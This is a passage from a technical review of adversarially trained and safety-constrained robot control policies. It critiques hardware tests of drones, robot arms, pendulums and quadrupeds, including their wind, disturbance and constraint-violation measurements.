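Here ω_t is the disturbance at step t, r_t is a signal that shows how the robot is performing, and λ² is the allowed gain. Checking this requires a whole flight, but training works with single steps. Zhai and colleagues therefore use a function F(s) that is never negative and behaves like energy stored in the system. The dissipation inequality limits how fast it can grow from one state s to the next, s′:

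E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖ω‖ − ‖r‖)

Adding this up over a flight shows why it is enough. On the left, every F between the first and last steps appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

F(end) − F(start) ≤ ½(λ² Σ‖ω‖ − Σ‖r‖)

F(end) can't be negative, so if the flight starts with F = 0, the right side can't be negative either. Over the whole flight, Σ‖r‖ is therefore at most λ² Σ‖ω‖.

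For example, let λ² be 0.4 and suppose a disturbance of size 1 produces an r of 0.3. F may then rise by at most ½(0.4 − 0.3) = 0.05. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 exceeds this limit by 0.05. Training subtracts α times this excess from the objectives of both the controller and the adversary.

Zhai and colleagues use the reward as r, but the bound makes sense for a signal that is small when the drone flies well, such as an error in its rotation speed. If r grew as the drone flew better, the bound would limit how well it could fly.

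Like other bounds of this kind, the constraint limits the adversary's effect on performance and involves no failure set. As written, the excess rises with the damage and falls with the size of the disturbance, so the adversary is penalized more for a small push that does a lot of damage than for a big push that the drone absorbs. Long and colleagues instead penalize their disturber for force, so it looks for ways to do damage with little force. Zhai and colleagues' version should make training more stable, but it steers the adversary away from the efficient attacks that are most important to find in a safety test.

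The proof also doesn't cover the controller they trained. It requires F to lie between two positive multiples of r, but they train a network for F to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Advantages average zero over the policy's own actions, so some must be negative unless all are zero. Their algorithm also sets α at the start and shows no step that adjusts it, so the constraint acts as a penalty with a fixed weight, which has the drawback that Ray and colleagues pointed out.

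### Motor noise in simulation, extra weight in flight

The simulated results are fairly strong. On four standard control tasks, Zhai and colleagues tested policies with 100 combinations of masses for two body parts, each between 0.1 and 1.9 times its original value, and counted the combinations in which a policy failed less than 2% of the time. On a one-legged hopping robot, their method averaged 38 such combinations, compared with 20 for the usual form of adversarial training and 22 for domain randomization over the same masses used in the test. On a simple pendulum, their method was no better than randomization. When they made the adversary stronger, the usual method stopped working on both pendulum tasks, but theirs still worked.

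One study trained a network to control how fast a quadrotor rotates about its three axes, then compared it with two other learned controllers under 10% random noise in the simulated motor signals. The study's controller overshot least on pitch and roll and sent smaller commands to the motors. All three oscillated badly on yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis. Because the noise was random, the test doesn't show how the controller would handle a disturbance chosen to defeat it.

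Zhai and colleagues then put the network on a real quadrotor with no further training. It flew through two racing gates with no load, with a 63.3 g load and with a 98.68 g load. They describe the flights as smooth and quick, but they made only one flight per load, and no other controller flew the same test.

Zhai and colleagues compared the network with a conventional PID controller, which corrects each error in proportion to its size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network's normalised average error in rotation speed was 0.22 on pitch, against 0.36 for the PID controller, and 0.12 on roll, against 0.32. On yaw, the network was worse, at 0.07 against 0.05. The network was usually following faster commanded rotations than the PID controller. Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that it responds faster, but it also means that the two controllers were not flying the same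 manoeuvre.

This hardware comparison can't show what the adversary or the constraint contributed. The table of flight errors omits the two learned baselines from the simulation, one without an adversary and one with a simpler adversary, so the improvement may come only from using a neural network instead of one particular PID controller. The study trains against an adversary and tests on a real robot, but its constraint limits only a gain, and neither the gate flights nor the error comparison measures that gain.

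### Five times the training wind

Studies of wind without an adversary better show what a test beyond the training bound looks like. Vaidya and Keshavan (2025), in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to build one controller for drones from 30 g to 2.1 kg. In simulation they drew the drone's arm length at random and derived its mass and inertia from it. A second network learned to infer the drone's properties and the wind from the last half second of motion and commands. The reward includes a crash penalty of 100, but there is no separate constraint.

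Vaidya and Keshavan trained their controller in simulated gusts of up to 1.5 m/s, with a little noise added and the total wind capped at 2.0 m/s. They report that, in simulation, the trained controller coped with wind of up to 10 m/s while flying circles and figures of eight at 2 m/s.

A 39 g Crazyflie flew in gusts of up to 2.5 m/s, 25% above the cap. It followed four paths, ten times each. Wind raised the root-mean-square tracking error from 4.4 to 6.2 cm on one path, from 5.1 to 7.6 cm on another, and by less than half a centimetre on the other two. The average rise over the four paths works out to 1.2 cm, although Vaidya and Keshavan report 1.6 cm.

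This is a real test outside the training range, with a published training limit, a stated flight wind and ten runs per condition. It doesn't measure safety, because an average error of 7.6 cm doesn't show how far the drone strayed at its worst moment, which someone flying it 15 cm from a wall would need to know.

The simulated drone also had more spare thrust than the real one. In the 10 m/s test, the simulated drone's maximum thrust was 2.5 times its weight, while the real Crazyflie could produce only 1.9 times its weight. A quadrotor holding its height can push sideways with a force of at most √(T² − 1) times its weight, where T is the thrust-to-weight ratio. That is 2.3 times the weight for the simulated drone and 1.6 times for the real one, so the real drone would run out of thrust sooner in a strong wind, however good its controller was.

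### GustPilot: gates, fans and frame hits

In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) counted how often a drone hit the frame of a gate it was supposed to fly through, a measure closer to constraint violation. Their learned policy decides how fast and in which direction the drone should fly. A separate controller uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) to turn that into thrust and rotation.

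INDI works without a model of the wind. It compares the desired acceleration with the acceleration that the sensors measure, then adjusts the thrust to correct the difference. If the drone should be flying straight but is accelerating to the left at 1 m/s², INDI adds enough thrust to the right to cancel that acceleration, whether a gust or something else caused it.

Habel and colleagues trained the policy with one gate and one simulated fan, whose position and strength changed at random. Training used no adversary, and it discouraged collisions with a 10-point reward penalty instead of a separate limit. They then flew a 50 g Crazyflie in four set-ups, ten times with INDI and ten times with the Crazyflie's standard PID controller.

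| Set-up | Controller | Flights completed | Gates missed | Frame hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six gates, no wind | INDI | 10 of 10 | 1 of 60 | 1 |
| Six gates, no wind | PID | 9 of 10 | 6 of 60 | 8 |
| Six gates, four fixed fans | INDI | 10 of 10 | 2 of 60 | 3 |
| Six gates, four fixed fans | PID | 0 of 10 | 20 of 60 | 20 |
| Four gates, fan carried after the drone | INDI | 10 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 5 |
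| Four gates, fan carried after the drone | PID | 6 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 22 |
| As above, with one gate moving | INDI | 9 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 5 |
| As above, with one gate moving | PID | 0 of 10 | 18 of 40 | 28 |

The number of frame hits in the first and third set-ups, and of INDI completions in the second, can be worked out from the overall success rate, which Habel and colleagues calculate as the average of the completion rate, the share of gates passed and the share of gates without a hit. By this measure, INDI scored 94.6% over the four set-ups.

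The completion rate is a poor guide to safety. With INDI, the drone completed 39 of 40 flights but hit a frame 14 times. If each gate counts for at most one hit per flight, those hits occurred in 6 to 14 of the 40 flights. Under a constraint that the drone must never touch a frame, the safe rate was therefore between 65% and 85%. A completed flight can also include a missed gate, since all ten INDI flights behind the moving fan counted as complete despite four misses.

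INDI's advantage over PID is large and appears in every set-up with wind. The comparison's one weakness is that the PID controller was the one that comes with the drone. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, tested learned controllers in simulated winds of up to 12 m/s and found that a conventional geometric controller, tuned once, never crashed. A well-tuned conventional baseline might have narrowed the gap in the gate flights too.

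The flights tested the policy on new arrangements, with more gates, more fans, and a person moving the fan and the gate. It is harder to tell whether the wind was also stronger than in training, because the published wind figures are for different places.

### WAND: obstacles and a learned wind estimate

In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) flew a larger drone, with a laser scanner and an onboard computer, through cluttered rooms. One network estimates the acceleration the wind causes from the last ten readings of thrust, attitude, acceleration and speed (a third of a second at 30 readings per second). The drone subtracts this estimate from its commands, and the navigation policy also uses it when choosing a route.

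The reward penalizes the policy for flying too close to an obstacle on its downwind side. The required distance is 0.5 m plus 0.3 m for every m/s² of estimated wind acceleration, or 1.1 m at 2 m/s². This rule resembles a safety constraint that tightens in strong wind, but training enforces it only as a penalty, alongside a 50-point penalty for a collision and a 100-point reward for reaching the goal. The simulated wind follows random constant, gusting and turbulent patterns and is not controlled by an adversary.

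In the flight tests, fans produced wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, which Tang and colleagues measured locally. Each method made ten flights in each of two rooms:

| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Same approach without the wind-aware policy | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| NavRL, an earlier learned policy | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
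| EGO-Planner, a conventional planner | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 |

The second row is the important comparison, because that version also cancels out the estimated wind and lacks only the wind-aware choice of route. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap of five or more flights about 13% of the time. In simulation, WAND succeeded more often than that version in all 12 windy settings, by 8.3 percentage points on average, with 50 flights per method in each setting.

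Tang and colleagues also measured safety in more detail in simulation than in the real flights. In a fixed simulated layout with a 7.5 m/s crosswind, they counted collisions separately from timeouts and measured the closest approach to an obstacle. With the wind from one side, WAND's successful flights kept an average minimum clearance of 0.38 m, compared with 0.09 m without the wind-aware policy. With the wind from the other side, the drone without that policy collided in all 20 flights. For the real rooms they list only successes, so a failed flight may have hit something or run out of time. The drone carries a laser scanner, so its logs could also supply the closest approach in each real flight.

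Two details limit how much transfer this test shows. The navigation policy went from simulation to the real drone unchanged, but Tang and colleagues retrained the wind estimator on about ten minutes of manual flight. They also trained the policy in winds of up to 15 m/s, so the test speed of 7.2 m/s was well within the training range. The real wind did differ from the simulated wind, which was equally strong everywhere in the room, because a fan's wind varies with position.

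### Why a wind speed is not a force

A force gauge on a rope measures the pull on the robot, but an anemometer measures air speed at only one point, which may be some way from the drone. According to *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), micro-drones lack the sensors to measure aerodynamic forces and moments in real time, so an idealised controller that receives the true disturbance in simulation can't run on the real machine.

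The wind from a fan varies greatly over short distances. In the jet model that Habel and colleagues used for training, half a metre in front of the fan, the air 20 cm to the side of the centre line moves only 57% as fast as the air on it. If drag grows with the square of the airspeed, a drone there feels about a third of the force it would on the centre line. A single reading therefore can't describe the force on a drone drifting across the edge of the jet, because that force changes within centimetres.

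Under the same model, the strongest wind in flight was near the edge of the training range. The simulated fans blew at 1 to 10 m/s, but those speeds apply at the fan's outlet. At 0.45 m, the closest that the INDI drone came to the fan, the model gives a steady wind of about 3.1 m/s for the strongest fan. The strongest wind that reached the drone behind the moving fan was 3.5 m/s, which training may still have covered because the simulation added turbulence and gusts.

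The drone's own speed matters as well, because drag depends on how fast the air moves relative to the drone. Habel and colleagues calculate it as:

F = ½ ρ C_dA ‖v_wind − v_drone‖ (v_wind − v_drone)

With an air density ρ of 1.225 kg/m³ and a drag area C_dA of 0.012 m², a 3.5 m/s wind exerts a force of 0.09 N on a hovering drone, about 18% of its weight. The force rises to 0.16 N if the drone flies into the wind at 1.1 m/s and falls to 0.04 N if it flies with the wind at the same speed. An anemometer would read 3.5 m/s in all three cases.

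Tang and colleagues' simulator uses a different law, in which the sideways drag grows in proportion to both the relative airspeed and the rotor speed. Both laws are simplifications, and they give different increases in force for the same increase in wind. Going from a 2 m/s to a 10 m/s wind multiplies the force on a hovering drone by 25 under the square law and by 5 under the proportional law. For a drone flying into the wind at 2 m/s, the factors are 9 and 3. The extra difficulty of "five times the training wind" therefore depends on the drag law and the drone's speed, so it can't be compared with "twice the training force" in a rope test.

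Wind speed also doesn't show how much force the drone has in reserve. Huang compared five kinds of simulated training wind, from still air and simple gusts to detailed simulations of the atmosphere. For a racing drone holding its position, the choice made little difference, and training with simple random gusts ranked first in every kind of test wind. He concludes that the drone's control authority, the force and torque available to correct itself, limits its robustness more than the realism of the training wind does. If that holds for real drones, a reported wind speed such as 7 m/s is hard to interpret without the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio.

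The trials also differed because another person carried the fan. Behind the moving fan, the INDI drone faced air at up to 3.5 m/s and came within 0.45 m of the fan, while the PID drone faced at most 1.67 m/s and came no closer than 0.98 m. Under the square law, a hovering drone would feel more than four times as much force in the faster air. The unequal conditions strengthen the result here, since the PID drone did worse in gentler wind, but they could as easily have favoured the new method.

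Tang and colleagues have a partial solution, although they used it only to train their estimator. They took the drone's acceleration from motion-capture cameras, which track its position, and subtracted the acceleration due to gravity and the commanded thrust. The remainder is the acceleration due to the wind and to any error in the assumed thrust. On real flights held out of training, the estimator's error against this remainder was 0.22 to 0.24 m/s². Multiplying the remainder by the drone's mass gives a force in newtons, which researchers could compare directly with the largest force in training. A laboratory that already has motion capture could log this force for every flight.

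### Adversary and safety cost in separate drones

Two searches of a preprint archive turned up no study that trained a quadrotor policy against an adversary and also logged a safety quantity in flight. One search was for constrained quadrotor tracking in wind, and the other was for adversarially trained quadrotor policies in wind from 2025 onwards. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover the wider web or look separately for racing drones.

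*Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Distributional Representation for Trustworthy Quadrotor UAV Tracking Control* (Wang and Boyle, 2023) is the nearest work on the constraint side. Its learned network predicts the disturbances that an existing wind estimate doesn't account for and passes them to a model predictive controller, which flies the drone by repeatedly planning the next second of flight. During training, each update raises the reward while the estimated cost is below an explicit limit b plus a small tolerance, and lowers the cost when it is above. This avoids the penalty weight λ, which can be sensitive to tuning.

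"Distributional" means that the network learns the whole range of possible future costs and rewards, not just their average. That could help with rare disasters, since a method that used the whole range could distinguish drones A and B, which meet the same average budget in very different ways. But Wang and Boyle average the distribution before comparing it with the limit, so their constraint would not distinguish the two drones.

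Training continued on the real quadrotor, so it matters whether the network met its constraint at the time of transfer. The switch from simulation came once the cost had settled, either below the limit or steadily above it, so a network could begin its real flights while still exceeding the limit. Compared with an earlier constrained method, this one reduced tracking errors by at least 61% in simulation but only 11% in the real world, which suggests that simulated wind results overstate what a constrained method gains in flight.

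*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains a controller against an adversary, but for aeroplanes rather than quadrotors. They take turns learning, each while the other's network stays fixed, and each one's reward is the negative of the other's. An adversary with that reward learns to cause poor flying in general and may miss crashes, as Shi and colleagues' first attack on the ANYmal missed falls.

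## Robot arms and bench-top pendulums

A robot arm bolted to a table mostly fails by dropping a cube, spilling a bag of sweets or otherwise mishandling objects, such as by knocking down a tower of blocks, since it can't fall over or be blown off course. Researchers have trained claws and laboratory pendulums against adversaries, and they have put arms under explicit safety constraints, but none of the projects below did both.

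### A claw with disturbed joints

The clearest hardware numbers on the adversary side come from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*. Their robot was the D'Claw, a robot claw that has to turn a three-armed object by 180 degrees within 40 time steps. They wanted a policy that could cope with joint motors in bad condition, so their adversary interferes with the joint commands:

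a = â + α ā

The policy's command â and the adversary's command ā both lie between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the amplitude α sets how much the adversary can interfere. At α = 0.6, the adversary can cut a full command of 1 to 0.4, and at α = 1 it can cancel any command.

Jian and colleagues trained the policy and the adversary in turn, for 20,000 simulated episodes each, with α at 0.6. They then copied both networks onto a real claw without further training. Their baseline was a policy trained with no disturbances. The table gives the number of successful turns in 50 attempts.

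| Disturbance | Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adversarially trained | 50 | 49 | 47 | 46 |
| Random noise | Baseline | 50 | 44 | 41 | 19 |
| Learned adversary | Adversarially trained | 50 | 43 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned adversary | Baseline | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Few hardware studies run the learned adversary on the real robot. The researchers knew the exact size of the disturbance, as in Shi and colleagues' orientation attack. At α = 0.5, with the same limit on the disturbance, the baseline succeeded 44 times under random noise and once under the adversary. Testing only with random noise would have made this policy seem fairly robust.

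The training bound of 0.6 lies between the second and third columns of results. Beyond it, the adversarially trained policy still coped with random noise. It did far better than the baseline at α = 1.0, though the gap of six successes at 0.8 could easily be chance. Against the learned adversary, its successes fell from 43 at 0.5 to 2 at 0.8. In simulation it also worked up to about 0.6 and failed above 0.8. Adversarial training therefore made the policy robust to random noise well past the bound, but to deliberate attacks only up to roughly the bound.

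The baseline was trained without disturbances, so it is a weak comparison. A policy trained with random noise of the same amplitude would have been a better test of how much the adversary helped. The study also has no safety constraint, and a failed attempt means only that the object did not turn far enough.

Jian and colleagues also studied interference from outside the robot, such as a person or a second machine, though only in simulation. One arm had to pick up a block and move it to a target while an adversary controlled a second arm across the table. The adversary learned to push the block off the table if it could reach it first, and otherwise to stretch its arm between the block and the first arm. The adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time and the ordinary policy about 30%. When the second arm moved at random, the ordinary policy did slightly better.

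### A worst case from a formula

A learned adversary may overlook the worst disturbance. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, avoid training one by calculating the disturbance directly. Their method, robust fitted value iteration, trains a single network V(x) that estimates the future reward from state x. The adversary wants to move the robot in the direction in which V falls fastest, which is the opposite of its gradient ∇V. If the disturbance may have a length of at most α, the worst choice is:

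ξ = −α ∇V / ‖∇V‖

With ∇V = (3, 4) and α = 0.1, the gradient has length 5 and the worst disturbance is (−0.06, −0.08). The policy uses the same gradient to move towards higher values, so neither the policy nor the adversary needs its own network.

Lutter and colleagues derive a formula like this for four kinds of disturbance, which act on the robot's motion, its motor commands, its sensor readings and its physical parameters. They let each parameter be wrong by up to 15%. The worst value is always at one end of that range, so if a heavier pendulum lowers V, the adversary makes it 15% heavier.

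The formulas require known equations of motion in which the motor command enters linearly, and for some disturbances the equations must also be smooth. They give the worst disturbance for the current V, so any error in V carries over to the adversary. This is still a much tighter check than relying on a second network that may not have learned to attack well.

The hardware tests used two machines, a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum. On the cartpole, a motorised cart has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. On the Furuta pendulum, a motor turns a horizontal arm with the pendulum hanging from its end. Small weights attached to the pendulum changed its dynamics. A weight on the opposite side of the axis partly counterbalances the pendulum, so it imitates a lighter pendulum. The unmodified pendulums weigh 127 g and 24 g, so a 15% error in mass is about 19 g and 3.6 g. A weight near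 the tip adds far more inertia than the same weight near the axis.

With the weights attached, the robust policy's trajectories barely changed, while the baselines' trajectories became erratic. On the cartpole, added weight caused slightly more failures. The policy swung the pendulum up but could not always balance it because of play in the cart's gears.

In the tests without extra weights, the success rates on the real machines correspond to 15 attempts per policy. On the cartpole, the robust policy succeeded in all 15, and the same method without an adversary succeeded in 11. Six baselines trained with domain randomization, which varied only the physical parameters, had between 0 and 15 successes. Lutter and colleagues attribute most of the difference between simulator and machine to the gears and friction of the cart's drive. The adversary could also disturb the motor commands, so it covered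 errors that the randomization left out.

On the Furuta pendulum, the robust policy and the version trained without an adversary both succeeded every time, but the robust policy scored −278 and the other −82, where closer to zero is better. The robust policy corrects small errors with large motor commands. Slight delays in the control loop made those commands arrive late, so the pendulum chattered while balancing. Lutter and colleagues conclude that robustness to changed dynamics can make a policy more sensitive to errors that were not part of its training, such as delays.

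This study has no failure set, but the motor limit always holds. The policy passes each command through an arctangent scaled to stay below the maximum, so no disturbance can push the command past it. This method makes it easy to limit the robot's own commands, but guaranteeing a limit on what happens to an object is much harder.

Strong adversaries caused trouble here as well. A variant that learned only from states its own policy visited never swung up either pendulum, because the adversary kept it from discovering that balancing was rewarded. It learned the task once Lutter and colleagues reduced the allowed disturbances. The version trained on states from the whole range learned it even with the adversary at full strength.

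### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand at OpenAI entirely in simulation. Their setup included a randomly initialised network that they called an adversary. Unless such a network is trained to make the hand fail, it is one more random disturbance and belongs with domain randomization.

Akkaya and colleagues credit the transfer to their robot platform and to automatic domain randomization, which widens the simulator's randomization ranges whenever the policy reaches a set level of performance. According to OpenAI, this eventually doubled performance on the real hand compared with the baseline, without manual tuning.

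OpenAI then tested the hand under conditions different in kind from those in training. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* lists a rubber glove, several fingers tied together and a stuffed giraffe that prodded the hand. Laughing Squid's *An Agile Robotic Hand That Can Solve Rubik’s Cubes* quotes OpenAI as saying that the hand could perform most flips and face rotations under every perturbation, though not at its best.

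A robot hand that completes most of its moves may still fail to solve a cube. If the hand completed 90% of its moves, it would get through a 15-move solution only 0.9^15 ≈ 21% of the time. *Cube Controversy* reports an overall success rate of 60% when the solution took 15 rotations or fewer and 20% when it took 26 or more. An attempt failed if the hand stalled or dropped the cube. Drops would make a natural failure set, but here they were used only to score the attempts.

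### Learning what counts as a spill

Work on explicit constraints for arms faces a different difficulty because many failures are easy to see but very hard to write as a formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a Franka Research 3 arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. A run failed if any Skittles fell out. The cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag, and no standard simulator models a soft bag full of them.

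Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on the real arm. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled. They used the recordings to train a world model, which compresses the camera images into a list of numbers z (the latent state) and predicts how z will change after a given action. They also labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe states and negative for spills. The safety value then follows from:

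V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here a is the arm's action and z′ is the predicted next state. V is negative if the arm cannot avoid a spill, even if nothing has fallen out yet. This is the Isaacs equation from the reach-avoid game without the target set or the adversary. Once the predicted V falls to a threshold, the resulting latent safety filter applies the action that keeps V highest.

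To get a policy that would reliably spill, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the Skittles in. On open bags, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. If the filter had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 3% of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter were single Skittles. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did no visible harm.

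These counts include only runs in which the arm grasped the bag, so they don't measure whether the filter made the arm miss the bag more often, which would be the arm's equivalent of staying safe by doing nothing.

Nakamura and colleagues measured unfinished runs in simulation, where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. They compared their filter with one based on a constrained Markov decision process, which estimates the risk of a violation and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Each row covers 50 runs.

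| Simulated block task | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 20% | 0% |

The number of runs with toppled blocks differs by only one between the two better filters. Their main difference is that the stricter risk filter left most of the blocks in place.

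The test outside the training conditions is the most informative part of the hardware work. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill and let the filter correct it. The filter prevented spills when only the appearance changed, with Skittles bags in two new colours and with a black cloth over the table. It failed when the physics changed too, with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer, feel like paper and hold sweets of a different weight. The researchers suspect that the image network recognised the new packets as bags, but the world model kept predicting the motion of a Skittles bag. The project has an explicit constraint and a hardware test under unseen conditions, but no adversary.

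### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can also be wrong in the dangerous direction and predict a safe outcome for an action it has never seen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, presented a remedy at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. They call this disagreement u and add it to the safety margin:

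margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds the threshold ε, the margin becomes negative and the filter treats the situation as a failure, even if the classifier does not detect one.

They set ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only a set of held-out recordings. Each recording gets a score that nearly all of its values of u stay below. With 99 recordings and an accepted error of 10%, ε is the 90th smallest score. The score of a new recording of the same kind will then be within ε at least 90% of the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't ensure that the filter will notice an unfamiliar one.

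In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode the policy in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and 8% of attempts ran out of time.

On hardware, a Franka arm played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and put them on top. Of the 720 recordings in the training data, 90 showed failures. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 motions that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with the new filter than with the earlier one. But a replayed motion can't react, so once the filter has moved the arm off its path, the rest of the motion may miss the tower, and the run counts as safe.

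Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs while it works. The method therefore doesn't cover a person bumping the table, which is the kind of disturbance an adversary would supply in training.

### Why contact is hard to put into limits

None of these projects combined an adversary, a separate safety limit and a test on a real arm. A study that combines all three may well exist, because this report did not include a systematic search of the 2025 and 2026 literature on arms trained under force, collision or joint limits. Still, there are good reasons why such a study would be harder to do with an arm than with a walking robot.

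A designer can describe the disturbances to a quadruped with a single force limit, such as any push on the torso of up to 50 N, but this works poorly for grasping because the force needed to move an object changes once the gripper closes. A 50 g block on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.4 slides under a push of 0.2 N. Once a gripper squeezes it with 10 N from each side, pulling it out takes about 8 N. An adversary limited to 1 N could therefore knock the block away before the grasp but do almost nothing afterwards.

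Jian and colleagues set no limit on their second arm, the adversary, because they saw no sensible way to restrict another robot's actions. It could therefore push the block off the table, after which no policy could succeed. Many of the disturbances that matter also aren't pushes, such as the stiffness of the M&M bags. The formulas of Lutter and colleagues don't solve these problems, because they assume smooth equations and the force on a finger jumps at the moment of contact.

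The constraint has the same problem. A quadruped should touch the ground only with its feet, which makes a fall easy to define, but an arm has to touch things to do its job. In the simulated block task, the arm may touch, push and tilt the neighbouring blocks as long as they stay up. A force limit would have to differ between an egg and a Jenga block, and a camera doesn't measure force. Joint limits are easier to define because they depend only on the robot. If a learned classifier estimates part of the constraint, the filter can't prevent a spill that the classifier misses.

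Safe fallbacks are also harder to find for arms. The Princeton quadrupeds could drop into a low stance and stay there, but an arm that freezes while holding an open bag upside down will still spill its contents.

Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could add an adversary by taking the worst of several world-model predictions instead of averaging over them, as their equation does. The model on their real arm makes only one prediction per action, but Seo and colleagues' Jenga filter already has five networks that each make one. An adversary using those networks could choose only among outcomes that at least one of the five predicts, and networks trained on the same 720 recordings can all be wrong in the same way.

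## Constraint violations logged on robots trained without an adversary

Most of the hardware tests so far recorded whether a robot fell, hit something or dropped an object. The researchers who recorded joint angles, speeds or torques and counted the readings outside the allowed range trained their policies without an adversary. Their studies serve as a comparison group, showing how often a real robot violates a constraint when nobody is trying to make it do so, and how well simpler remedies work.

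### A safety cost that grows where simulators disagree

Engineers can combine domain randomization with a safety budget by keeping the average cost over all the random draws within the limit d. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail on a real robot. In one version of its example, a robot chooses between two actions. In every simulator, action 1 leads to an unsafe state 60% of the time and action 2 leads to it 50% of the time. In reality, the figures are 70% and 60%. The budget allows 60%, and reaching the unsafe state also earns a reward, so training picks action 1, which meets the budget in every simulator but exceeds it on the real robot.

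As and colleagues then bound the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + K × average distance between simulated and real next states

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the simulator's predicted states to turn them into the real ones. K equals Lγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. With γ = 0.99, K is 99 times L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large extra cost.

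Nobody can measure this distance before the robot runs. SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", estimates it from how much different simulators disagree:

1. The program draws many simulated robots with random physical properties and runs the policy on each.
2. At every step, it also calculates where the same action would take the robot under n other random draws.
3. It computes the variance of these predictions for each state variable and adds the variances up to get υ.
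4. It replaces the step's cost c with c + λυ, and an ordinary constrained learning algorithm trains the policy to keep this larger cost within d.

For example, if four draws predict that the torso will be rolling at 1, 1, 3 and 3 rad/s after the same action, the variance is 1. With λ = 0.3, the step then has a cost of 0.3 even if every joint is inside its limit. The policy learns to avoid situations whose outcome depends on details the simulator may have wrong. On a simulated quadruped, υ rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped.

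### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that any policy that solves the penalised problem also meets the budget on the real robot. The proof uses the true distance to the real robot, taken from the worst simulator in the range. It also assumes that a small change in the robot's state causes only a proportionally small change in its expected future cost. This assumption fits poorly with walking, where a foot that clears a step by 1 mm and one that catches on it can lead to very different outcomes.

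Replacing the true distance with υ also requires that the real robot behave much like the mixture of randomized simulators, that the set of possible states be bounded, and that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. The variance then bounds the distance with high probability, apart from a term for the remaining mismatch, which more draws can't remove.

It matters most whether the simulators disagree where they are wrong. If none of them models the flexing of the robot's legs, they can all agree and all be wrong. This happens in the two-action example, where every simulator is identical. The variance there comes only from chance and is almost the same for both actions (0.24 and 0.25). The penalty still puts action 1 over the budget, but only in the way that a smaller budget would.

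The theory doesn't give a usable value for λ either. As and colleagues start with a large value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, even the first run is safe. The transfer is zero-shot in that no network trains on real data, but the researchers ran several networks on the robot before choosing λ, so the final result isn't an entirely fresh test.

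### The Go1 and the race car

Yarden As and colleagues ran SPiDR on a Unitree Go1 quadruped and a remote-controlled race car. The Go1 followed commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range. They chose joint angles because the robot measures them reliably and its legs can hit each other when the joints move too far. The race car had to reach a goal. It incurred a cost proportional to its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, and a cost of 1 for each time step outside the arena.

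As and colleagues tested each policy in ten trials on the Go1 or five on the car, and they plot the measured costs against the budget without listing the values. On both robots, SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget. The policies trained with plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the Go1, the researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the learning algorithm. The Go1 earned about as much reward with SPiDR as with domain randomization. The car earned more with SPiDR because the policy trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal.

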